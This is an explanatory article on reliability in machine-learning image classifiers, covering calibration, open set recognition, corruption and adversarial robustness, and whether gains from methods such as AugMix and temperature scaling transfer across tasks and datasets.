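# Specialised reliability techniques in machine learning, and whether their gains transfer across tasks and datasets

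## What is a reliability task, and what would it mean for a gain to transfer?

Machine learning researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on in-distribution data, meaning test data from the same source as the training data. This isn't enough once the classifier is in use, because its inputs will drift away from the training data, some of its answers will be wrong, and occasionally an input will be unrelated to anything in the training set. Reliability is how well a model copes with these problems. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to work consistently across real-world settings, and takes the term from reliability engineering, which deals with risk assessment and fault tolerance.

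In practice, researchers test one aspect of reliability at a time, each with its own benchmark and score, and then design techniques to raise that score. Each such test is a reliability task. A gain transfers if a technique developed for one task or dataset also improves results on another that it was not tuned for.

### How one classifier can fail

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Screening for it means reading very large numbers of photographs of the back of the eye, and software now does some of this reading. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google and Verily that has screened more than 600,000 patients in the state of Tamil Nadu. A typical classifier for this task takes a photograph and computes a raw number, called a logit,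 for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The answer with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the classifier's confidence.

Suppose a clinic buys a new camera. The disease looks the same to a doctor, but colour, noise and resolution have changed a little, and the classifier may start to make mistakes. Brant and colleagues list camera environments, machine calibration and drift in the patient population among the things that can alter performance. The FDA (2023), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared a similar product, EyeArt, for only three camera models. The manufacturer supported the addition of one of them, the Topcon NW400, with a clinical study.

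A patient may also have a disease that was absent from the training data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, point out that a standard classifier with nine retinal categories will assign one of the nine to any image, even one that does not show a retina, and can give that category a high probability. Softmax makes the nine probabilities sum to one, so no probability is left for "none of these".

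A classifier can also fail on ordinary inputs. It might label a sight-threatening case harmless with confidence 0.98, even though the camera is familiar and the disease is in the training set. A clinic that sends only low-confidence photographs to an ophthalmologist would miss this case.

### The tasks and their usual measures

The new camera corresponds to a test of accuracy under distribution shift, which means any difference between the training data and the data in use. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) built such a test from two public collections in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. In their Country Shift task, the classifier is trained on 35,126 photographs from EyePACS and tested on 2,929 from APTOS, which were taken in India, of different patients and with different equipment. This is a natural shift because it comes from how the data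 were gathered. Tests of corruption robustness instead add artificial noise, blur, weather effects or compression to existing images. Tests of adversarial robustness search for small changes to an image, within a fixed size limit, that cause an error.

All these cases are scored by accuracy, but accuracy can be used to compare robustness in more than one way. Suppose classifier A falls from 95% on the old camera to 80% on the new one, while classifier B falls from 90% to 78%. A is still the better choice for the clinic. But *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) divides shifted accuracy by in-distribution accuracy, and on that measure B scores higher (0.87 against 0.84). Other researchers fit a line through many models, use it to predict each model's shifted accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy, and count only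 the excess over the prediction, which is called effective robustness. So "more robust" can mean that a model gets more answers right under shift, or only that it gets more right than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

Calibration concerns the confidence figure itself. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with an example: out of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in the bin:

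$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If 100 photographs have an average confidence of 0.95 and the classifier gets 85 of them right, the gap is 0.10. If another 100 have an average confidence of 0.65 and it gets 60 right, the gap is 0.05, and the ECE over both bins is 0.075. A perfect ECE is zero, but a classifier that achieves it may not be useful. In the EyePACS test set, 19.2% of the photographs show sight-threatening disease. A program that answered "no" with a confidence of 0.808 for every photograph would have an ECE of zero and would miss every patient who needed treatment.

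That program also fails at error detection, which asks whether wrong answers receive lower confidence than right ones. Here only the order of the scores matters. The standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\bigl(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\bigl(s(x^{+}) = s(x^{-})\bigr)$$

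For error detection, the positive cases are the classifier's mistakes, and the score $s$ is its confidence with the sign reversed. The program that always answers "no" gives every case the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. Halving every confidence would make the ECE much worse but would not change the AUROC, because the cases would stay in the same order.

Selective prediction uses the ranking to decide when the model should abstain. In Band and colleagues' version, the classifier refers the most uncertain share of photographs to a medical expert and is scored on the rest. Repeating this for every referral rate traces an accuracy-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of cases the model keeps. Suppose a classifier makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 photographs, which gives it 90% accuracy at full coverage. If it refers the 200 photographs it is least certain about, and these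 include 70 of the mistakes, 30 mistakes remain in 800 answers and accuracy rises to 96.25%. Referring 200 at random would leave accuracy at about 90%. The height of the curve therefore depends on both the ranking and the initial number of mistakes, and a technique can raise it by improving either.

The unknown disease calls for open set recognition, in which the model has to classify inputs from the known classes and flag inputs that belong to none of them. Flagging is again a ranking problem, commonly measured with AUROC, with the unknown cases now as the positives. The score used for ranking is often the same too. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the maximum softmax probability to find both a classifier's errors and out-of-distribution inputs.

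Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the two tasks are distinct, because a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known label to assign, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. A photograph on the border between mild and moderate retinopathy should produce an uncertain prediction even though it is ordinary training material. An unfamiliar disease may share the features that separate two known grades, in which case the classifier will grade it with confidence.

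### What counts as out-of-distribution

The phrase "out-of-distribution detection" goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), but researchers have since disagreed about which of two kinds of shift it covers. In a covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same, as with the new camera. In a semantic shift, new classes appear. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detection method, counts only semantic shifts and treats inputs with a covariate shift as in-distribution, because the classifier ought to be able to handle them. Tran and colleagues note that recent work uses "out-of-distribution" for test data with any type of shift, and they use "open set recognition" when they mean new classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) argues that the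 choice depends on the application. It says the relevant distribution for most tasks is that of the labels, but a game-playing system that wasn't designed to work in other environments should refuse any changed input.

The choice of definition can change a detector's score even when the model stays the same. Suppose a detector flags every photograph from the new camera. Under the narrow definition these flags are false alarms and lower its AUROC, while under the broad one they are correct and raise it. It is also sometimes unclear which kind of shift a task involves. In the Severity Shift task of Band and colleagues, the training photographs show moderate retinopathy at worst, and the test photographs show severe or proliferative disease. Those grades are new classes on the five-point clinical scale. But Band and colleagues merge the grades into two classes, sight-threatening or not, and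 moderate disease already counts as sight-threatening, so every test photograph belongs to a class the model saw in training.

From here on, "distribution shift" means any difference from the training data, and "open set recognition" applies only to new classes. "Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" means flagging inputs that differ from the training data, and each use of the term must specify the kind of difference. Many benchmarks further divide these inputs into near-OOD, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD, which clearly do not.

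### Three areas of reliability

Tran and colleagues sort ten types of task into three areas. One area, uncertainty, covers calibration, selective prediction, open set recognition and label uncertainty. Label uncertainty tasks compare the model's probabilities with the spread of human raters' answers on inputs where the raters disagree. Another area, robust generalisation, covers the quality of predictions on in-distribution data, under covariate shift, and under subpopulation shift, where the test data come from only part of the training population (for example, a classifier trained on dogs in general and tested on terriers). Its measures include accuracy, as well as log-likelihood and the Brier score, which both grade the whole set of predicted probabilities.

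Their remaining area, adaptation, is learning from little data. In few-shot learning, the model gets between 1 and 25 labelled examples per class. A related task measures calibration and open set recognition with equally few labels. In active learning, the model also helps choose which examples people should label next, and its accuracy is measured against the number of labels acquired. For a hospital with a new camera and only a few hundred graded photographs from it, adaptation may matter more than anything else on the list.

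Corso and colleagues divide reliability differently, scoring five properties: in-distribution accuracy, robustness to distribution shift, adversarial robustness, calibration and OOD detection. Their list includes adversarial robustness, which is not among Tran and colleagues' ten tasks, but omits adaptation. The meaning of a claim that a technique improves "reliability" therefore depends partly on which properties are counted. Tran and colleagues require a reliable model to do well in all three areas without customisation for each task, and they consider it unknown how far advances on single tasks connect to the rest.

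### Three things "transfer" can mean

Suppose a team trains its retina classifier on artificially blurred photographs, and its accuracy on blurred photographs goes up. The team might then claim that the same model has also improved at another task, such as flagging unknown diseases. One can check this by testing the finished model on that task.

A different claim is that the same method improves results on another dataset. To test this, someone trains new classifiers, perhaps for chest X-rays, with and without the blurring, and compares them, without using the original model. The method could pass this test on every dataset without improving the detection of unknown diseases.

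People who use a benchmark to choose between methods also assume that the methods will rank in the same order elsewhere. That ranking can change even when the gains transfer. Suppose method A beats ordinary training by four points on one dataset and method B beats it by two, while on a second dataset A gains one point and B gains three. Both gains have transferred, but anyone who chose A for the second dataset because of its result on the first has chosen the worse method. The ranking can also stay the same when the gains do not transfer. If A loses one point on the second dataset and B loses three, A still ranks above B, but ordinary training is better than both.

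If the team retunes the method on the second task or dataset before reporting the score, the result no longer supports any of the three claims. It shows that the method can work there after tuning, but not that the gain carried over.

### Correlation across models and the effect of a technique

Corso and colleagues ask how models from different training approaches perform on each reliability measure, and how the measures relate to one another across models. An answer to the second question does not by itself show what a technique will do.

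Imagine that somebody collects fifty published retina classifiers and finds that the more accurate ones also have lower ECE. The natural inference is that work on one measure brings the other along. Temperature scaling is a simple counterexample. This technique, which Guo and colleagues tested for calibration, takes a finished classifier and divides all its logits by a single number $T$, chosen on held-out data, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

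$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

With $T$ above one, the probabilities become less extreme, and the ECE of an overconfident model can fall substantially. But dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest, so the predictions and accuracy don't change. The correlation among the fifty classifiers may be real and still be useless for predicting the effect of this intervention. It could have arisen because the better classifiers had all trained on more data, which improved both measures. The fifty classifiers may also amount to fewer than fifty independent examples, if most of them derive from a handful of designs and training sets.

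A lack of correlation doesn't prove that gains fail to transfer, either. Suppose a technique adds two points to accuracy under shift and two points to AUROC for every model that uses it. If all fifty classifiers use it, the correlation between the two measures stays the same, because every classifier's scores rise by the same amount. Measures that were uncorrelated before will still be uncorrelated, even though the technique improved both.

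To measure what a technique does, one has to train the same architecture on the same data with the same training budget, with and without the technique, over several random seeds, and score every task at the end. The baseline needs as much tuning as its rival, or the measured difference will include the benefit of the extra tuning. Guo and colleagues came close to this design when they separately varied a network's depth, width and strength of regularisation and measured the ECE, but they still wrote that they "cannot claim causality". A deeper network also has more parameters and can fit its training data more closely, so any of these could explain a change in ECE. This matters less for transfer, where the question is whether adding the technique changes both scores, whatever the mechanism. A more serious limit is that such an experiment covers only one model and one dataset at a time, while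 a correlation can cover hundreds of models. A correlation may be all that a clinic needs if it only wants to choose among existing classifiers.

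## Why did separate benchmarks produce separate families of methods?

Researchers rarely test one technique on several reliability tasks under controlled conditions. Tran and colleagues attribute this to earlier work's typical focus on narrow settings. Many researchers concentrated on accuracy and calibration error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on corrupted versions of it. Others worked on open set recognition and produced methods that improve only that task, "often at the expense of other downstream tasks". Tran and colleagues say this has fragmented research techniques, and that it remains unknown how well advances on single tasks connect to a broader set of tasks and datasets.

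Anyone can check the claim that the work was narrow by reading it. Whether narrow work caused the techniques to diverge is harder to establish, because the tasks themselves differ and might have needed different techniques anyway. Testing the claim that open set methods do harm elsewhere requires experiments, and Tran and colleagues cite none beside it. They also had a stake in these claims because they were introducing PLEX, a pair of large pretrained models meant to do well on every task without separate tuning. Their claims are therefore worth checking against the history of particular benchmarks.

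### Image corruptions and data augmentation

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that tests how classifiers trained on ImageNet (about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes) cope with poor image quality. It applies 15 corruption algorithms to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at five severities each, producing 75 damaged copies of the validation set. Three of the algorithms add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four blur the image (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), and four imitate weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness). The other four change the contrast, stretch small regions, pixelate the image or compress it as a JPEG.

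To score a classifier, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ of a corruption $c$. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divide this sum by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 ratios:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

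ResNet-50, a later network that many robustness papers use as their standard model, has a corruption error of 80% on Gaussian noise, meaning it makes four mistakes for every five that AlexNet makes. Its mCE over all 15 corruptions is 76.7%, but it also makes far fewer mistakes on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0% on this measure, so it loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does. They conclude that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks.

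The mCE depends only on a network's top answers, not on its confidence in them, so even a perfect calibration method would not change the score. Every test image also belongs to one of the 1,000 known classes, so a network gains nothing from being able to detect that an object is unfamiliar.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also set rules for training. Researchers may use the ImageNet training set, any other training sets, standard alterations such as cropping and mirroring, and other distortions such as uniform noise. They should not train on the 15 test corruptions, and must say so if they do. This matters because, in earlier experiments, networks fine-tuned on one type of blur did not become robust to other types. The benchmark includes four extra corruptions for tuning, such as speckle noise and spatter, which are not part of the test.

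Under these rules, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) was an obvious technique to try. A researcher could keep ResNet-50 and its training set, change only how the images looked during training, and attribute any fall in mCE to that change. The finished network would need no extra computation to run. Hendrycks and Dietterich had already reported that adding copies of the photographs repainted in other visual styles cut ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%. A much larger network, ResNeXt-101, also scored well, reaching 62.2% with ordinary training.

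The technique that Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) present in *AugMix* shows how closely a method can fit its benchmark. AugMix starts with a training photograph, say of a dog, and makes three altered copies. Each copy goes through a random chain of one to three operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of colour levels, and the strength of each operation is random too. AugMix then averages the three copies pixel by pixel with random weights $w_i$ that sum to one, for instance 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Finally, it blends the average with the original photograph, using another random weight $m$ between zero and one:

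$$x_{\mathrm{augmix}} = m\,x_{\mathrm{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x_{\mathrm{orig}})$$

Earlier schemes applied many operations in a row, which produces variety but can also degrade the picture until it hardly resembles a dog. Blending solves this problem because the result stays close to the original while still differing from it in many ways.

AugMix makes two such blends of each photograph and passes them through the network together with the original. The training loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises a wrong answer on the original, as usual, and a second term penalises disagreement among the three predicted distributions:

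$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\mathrm{orig}}, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\Bigl(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\mathrm{orig}}\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{\mathrm{augmix1}}\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{\mathrm{augmix2}}\|M]\Bigr)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $M$ is the average of the three distributions, and $\mathrm{KL}[p\|M]$ measures how far $p$ lies from that average. The bracketed sum, divided by three, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the predictions are identical. $\lambda$ sets how much weight agreement gets.

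Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much each part of AugMix contributed on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of a ten-class dataset of small images. A standard network had an error rate of 26.9%. Random chains of operations lowered it to 17.0%, mixing the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the agreement term lowered it to 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix cut ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%, and it also slightly improved accuracy on clean images.

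The rules of ImageNet-C shaped the method. Hendrycks and colleagues took their operations from another augmentation method, AutoAugment, but removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and a masking operation called Cutout, because these might overlap with the test corruptions. They also used no noise or blur. These exclusions keep the comparison fair, but they don't show whether the gain extends to natural shifts.

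### Unknown classes and new scores

A classifier tested on ImageNet-C always has a correct answer available. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, objected that almost all experiments in computer vision had this property, while real applications meet objects from classes that nobody included in training. They proposed a measure of how "open" a test is, based on the number of classes in training, in testing and among the targets that the system must identify:

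$$\mathrm{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times |\mathrm{training\ classes}|}{|\mathrm{testing\ classes}| + |\mathrm{target\ classes}|}}$$

If a retina classifier trains on nine diseases and has to identify those nine, openness is zero when the test contains only those diseases and about 18% when the test contains 18 diseases.

Their main target was the support vector machine, or SVM, a standard classifier of the time. A linear SVM separates two classes with a plane. If dogs lie on one side and birds and frogs on the other, anything on the dog side gets the label "dog", including a raccoon whose features are far from those of any dog in the training set. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from known data open space, and define the risk of labelling it as

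$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

where $f(x)$ is 1 if the classifier says "dog" and 0 otherwise, $O$ is the open space, and $S_O$ is a large ball that contains both the open space and the training dogs. The ratio is the share of the "dog" territory that has no training data near it. Open set recognition, on their definition, means finding the classifier that minimises this risk plus a weighted measure of error on the training data. Their own solution, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane, so that the label "dog" applies only between the two.

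Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014), in *Multi-Class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion*, extended the SVM approach by estimating the probability that an input belongs to each known class. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, brought the problem to deep networks. They found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs receive a low softmax probability for every class, so a simple threshold would fail to reject most of them. Other researchers had also produced "fooling" images, which are unrecognisable but receive very high probabilities.

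Their alternative, OpenMax, replaces the softmax step of a trained network. It uses the whole list of logits, which Bendale and Boult call the activation vector, because the pattern across classes carries information. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also tends to produce high values for other sharks and for whales, and low values for baseballs. An image of rocks may produce its highest value for "baseball" but lack the rest of the pattern that baseballs usually produce.

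OpenMax first averages the activation vectors of the correctly classified training images in each class, then measures how far each of those images lies from its class average. It fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances, which show how atypical a genuine member of the class can be. This distribution comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. When a new image arrives, OpenMax measures its distance from the averages of the top-ranked classes and uses each class's fitted distribution to estimate the probability that the image is an outlier. It lowers those classes' logits accordingly and adds the amount removed to a new "unknown" entry. As *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) points out, the probability of the unknown class therefore comes from the activation scores of the known ones.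 OpenMax then applies softmax to all the entries and rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

In a typical test of such systems, a researcher hides some classes of a dataset during training and mixes them back in at test time. Scheirer and colleagues preferred to evaluate the results with the F-measure, which combines precision and recall at a chosen threshold. Tran and colleagues use AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, so the "unknown" score needn't be a probability and nobody has to choose a threshold. A researcher can compute ten different scores from one trained network's activations and publish the one with the highest AUROC, without changing the network's accuracy or softmax confidences.

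Training losses offered another way to raise the AUROC. A distance-based score works better when each class forms a tight cluster, and centre loss pulls the examples of a class towards a common point during training. *Evaluation of Various Open-Set Medical Imaging Tasks with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that such losses can be combined with OpenMax's extreme value step. Oza and Patel (2019), in *C2AE*, added a separate training stage for the open set task. They first train an encoder and a classifier in the usual way. Then, as *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (2024) describes, they freeze those weights and train a decoder. Training the decoder can't change the accuracy on known classes because the encoder and classifier are frozen.

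### Calibration and adversarial training

Calibration researchers tried to improve a different number, the ECE. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant $T$. If a classifier with two possible answers produces logits of 4 and 0, its confidence is 0.98. With $T = 2$, the logits become 2 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.88. Researchers usually choose the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out labelled data, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, distinguish such post-hoc methods from methods that act during training. Label smoothing, for example, trains the network towards targets slightly below full certainty, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies easily. Other methods add a penalty for the gap between confidence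 and accuracy. All of these methods directly affect the ECE, and temperature scaling can lower it in minutes without retraining the model.

Adversarial training grew out of a contest with attackers. It runs the attacker's search while the network $f_\theta$ learns, looking for the most damaging change $\delta$ within a fixed budget $b$, and trains the network on the results:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le b} \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

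A common way to carry out the inner search is to take several small steps that each increase the loss, bringing the image back within the budget whenever it goes outside. The search has to run again for every batch of images, which Hendrycks and colleagues say tends to lengthen training by an order of magnitude. In their experiments on clean CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training also raised the average error rate over four architectures from 5.4% with standard training to 17.3%. People who judge methods by their accuracy under attack may accept these drawbacks, but few people competing on ordinary accuracy or on mCE would.

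### What keeps the methods apart

Three years after Tran and colleagues, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, described "parallel streams of research" on individual aspects of network quality, "developing mostly orthogonally". They found this surprising, since most applications need several of these qualities together. Both groups were introducing their own attempts at a broader evaluation, so they had an interest in describing the field this way, but the details of the papers support their statements.

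The methods differ partly because the benchmarks measure different things. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average performance over a set of corruptions, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance under perturbations of limited size. A method that works on most noise patterns but fails on a rare one does well on average and badly in the worst case.

The rules about data also conflict. Adversarial training consists of training on the attack, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions. They allow extra training sets of any kind, but in open set recognition an extra training set that includes the hidden classes can invalidate the test. Methods also need different data for tuning. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, researchers tune OpenMax's settings on validation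 data that include examples of unseen classes. Temperature scaling needs only labelled examples of the known classes. To compare methods from different families fairly, researchers would have to decide which rules to apply.

Reported baselines for the same model can differ even within a single lineage of methods. Hendrycks and Dietterich give ResNet-50 an mCE of 76.7%, while Hendrycks and colleagues, writing in the same year, give it 80.6%, though the clean error is 23.9% in both papers. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C, which may account for such gaps. AugMix improves mCE by 12.2 points over the baseline in its own paper, but the improvement would be 8.3 points over the older figure. Anyone who compiles a table from several papers' numbers could therefore mistake a difference in image processing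 for a better method.

Authors also leave out tasks that don't suit their method or their design, often for good reasons. Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to reject many adversarial images but excluded them from their experiments because, they explained, the outcome would depend mainly on which images they generated. For example, a shark disguised as a baseball would be easy to reject, but a hammerhead disguised as a great white would not. Hesse and colleagues tested 326 models on nine qualities and excluded OOD detection, because a detection result applies to a particular combination of model and detection method. Open set researchers have put much of their effort into scores attached to a model, so a survey that ranks models alone can't easily include their work.

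Such omissions can hide useful results. Other researchers soon broke adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial attacks, which would normally rule it out on an adversarial benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it on a different task, measuring how often a network changes its answer as an image gradually brightens, tilts or blurs. A model fine-tuned with the defence changed its answer 41% less often than one without it.

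None of this proves that the benchmarks caused the split. Researchers were training networks on blurred images by 2016, three years before ImageNet-C, and OpenMax continued a line of work that had begun with SVMs. Some of the techniques therefore came first, and the benchmarks then gave researchers a score to improve. In both lineages, some of the same people helped define the task and develop methods for it. Boult co-wrote both the definition of open set recognition and OpenMax, and Hendrycks co-wrote both ImageNet-C and AugMix. But Hendrycks also co-wrote the 2016 baseline for detecting errors and out-of-distribution inputs, so the lineages were never completely separate. AugMix was also tested for calibration, and it reduced average calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 23.0% to 8.5%. Tran and colleagues' account of narrow work is right about the general pattern, but it doesn't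 fit every paper.

### An attempt at common ground

In *Uncertainty Baselines*, Nado, Band and colleagues (2021), a group that included many of the later PLEX authors, tried to make methods easier to compare. They attributed the lack of competitive comparisons to the computation needed for tuning, the small number of baselines in most papers, and poor documentation. Each paper had its own code and experimental protocol. They added that when researchers re-examined a body of work, they often found that a simple baseline was the best method, which the original experiments had missed because they were flawed or had tuned the baseline too little.

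Uncertainty Baselines addressed this separation with a shared code library of 19 methods across 9 tasks, each task with at least five metrics. It supplied a full training script for every combination, and trained models for many, so that others could start from a reproduced result. The tasks used images, text and tables, and included detecting diabetic retinopathy. A user could train one model on ImageNet and immediately see its accuracy and calibration error on the ordinary test set, on ImageNet-C and on two other shifted versions.

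Coverage was uneven. Nado and colleagues counted 83 baselines, whereas testing every method on every task would have required 171. They list twelve methods for ImageNet but only four for diabetic retinopathy and three for a dataset of requests to a conversational assistant. Tuning also varied. For the retinopathy task they ran two rounds of 50 trials and published the results, while for ImageNet and CIFAR they referred users to the original papers. Most of the methods listed for ImageNet and CIFAR combine several networks or treat a network's weights as uncertain, and the lists don't include AugMix, OpenMax or adversarial training. The library therefore lets researchers compare uncertainty methods on many measures, but it is much less useful for comparing methods designed for corruption, open set recognition and adversarial attacks. Nado and colleagues left the legend off their chart of ImageNet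 results so that readers would not use it to pick a winner, and pointed to the online leaderboards instead.

### Newer papers with wider checks

Recent work on a single task can look broader than older work. Horowitz and Gal's October 2026 paper on calibration introduces NeSCal, which finds the ten nearest neighbours of each training example in the network's internal representation and penalises the network when neighbours receive different predictions. Like AugMix, NeSCal uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence for its penalty, but it compares different examples rather than altered copies of one. It improved the negative log-likelihood over ordinary training in all eleven settings they tested, which covered images, text and tables.

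On corrupted images, NeSCal improved accuracy and the ranking of errors, measured by AUROC, over ordinary training in all five image settings. It improved ECE and negative log-likelihood in four. With wrong labels in the training data, it improved ECE in all four conditions but negative log-likelihood in only one.

Horowitz and Gal applied temperature scaling to every method they compared, which is a stricter test than many calibration methods have faced. On the CIFAR datasets, the methods' ECE differed by 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before scaling and by 0.5 to 1.1 afterwards. Much of the apparent progress in training for calibration could therefore have been achieved by fitting one parameter, the temperature, after training. NeSCal did not have the best ECE before scaling, but it kept its advantage in negative log-likelihood afterwards.

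Horowitz and Gal's choice of competing methods is more traditional. They compare NeSCal with ordinary training and six other training methods for calibration. They acknowledge that mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, is also known to improve calibration, but they leave it out of the comparison because they consider it "an augmentation protocol rather than an objective". They also leave out AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues designed for corrupted images. This is only one paper, but it suggests that authors may add tests from other tasks more readily than they add competing methods. The corruption results show that NeSCal helps compared with ordinary training, and that it was more accurate than the other calibration methods in four of the five image settings. They don't show whether AugMix would work better for someone with corrupted images.

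## Does robustness to artificial image corruptions carry over to other kinds of shift?

AugMix reduced ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that uses software to apply 15 types of corruption to clean photographs. When a clinic buys a new camera, its images change in ways that nobody programmed. AugMix would help there only if its robustness extended to corruptions outside the benchmark and to shifts that aren't artificial. Researchers have tested both, as well as the narrower question of whether training on one corruption helps with another.

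### From one corruption to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Each specialised network was trained on a single type of distortion. On that type, it beat human observers, who saw each image for a fifth of a second, by a large margin. On other types, the training helped slightly in a few cases and did harm in others, compared with training on ordinary colour photographs.

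In the clearest failure, a network trained on images with uniform noise performed close to chance on images with salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa, although the two types of noise look much alike to a person. Uniform noise adds a random amount, within fixed limits, to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels black or white.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained one network on every distortion except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Both networks reached high accuracy on the eight distortions they had trained on, but they classified only 11% to 14% of images correctly with the noise left out of their training. A network trained on that noise classified more than 70% correctly.

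In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on the full ImageNet, training ResNet-50s on some of the corruptions and testing them on many more. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 42.1% accuracy over all the corruptions. Eight of the thirteen networks trained on a single corruption scored lower, even though the average included the corruption they had trained on. Training on fog gave 37.9%. Training on defocus blur gave 18.2%, and that network also classified clean photographs poorly. Gaussian noise was the best single corruption to train on, at 45.6%.

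A network that trained on four corruptions together (Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression) did better, averaging 51.8%. Its accuracy on clean photographs fell from 76.1% to 72.7%, and part of the gain came directly from the four corruptions it had trained on. Taori and colleagues conclude that robustness sometimes transfers between corruptions, but that most of these networks are robust only to what they trained on.

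### Why training on noise can hurt in fog

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for some of the harm. Fourier analysis describes an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves are broad changes in brightness, such as a light sky above dark ground, and high-frequency ones are fine detail, such as fur or grain. Most of the energy in a natural photograph is at low frequencies, but Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so relative to the photograph it mostly disturbs the fine detail. Many kinds of blur also remove or change fine detail, while fog and changes of contrast act mainly on the broad pattern.

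A classifier can use either an image's low frequencies, which carry the broad pattern, or its high frequencies, which carry the fine detail. When Yin and colleagues removed everything but the low frequencies from ImageNet, leaving little more than globs of colour, a network still classified over 30% of the images correctly. With only high frequencies, which people can barely see, a network reached 50%. They hypothesise that noise during training makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to depend on the broad pattern. This would help with noise and blur but leave the network more exposed to fog, which disturbs the broad pattern.

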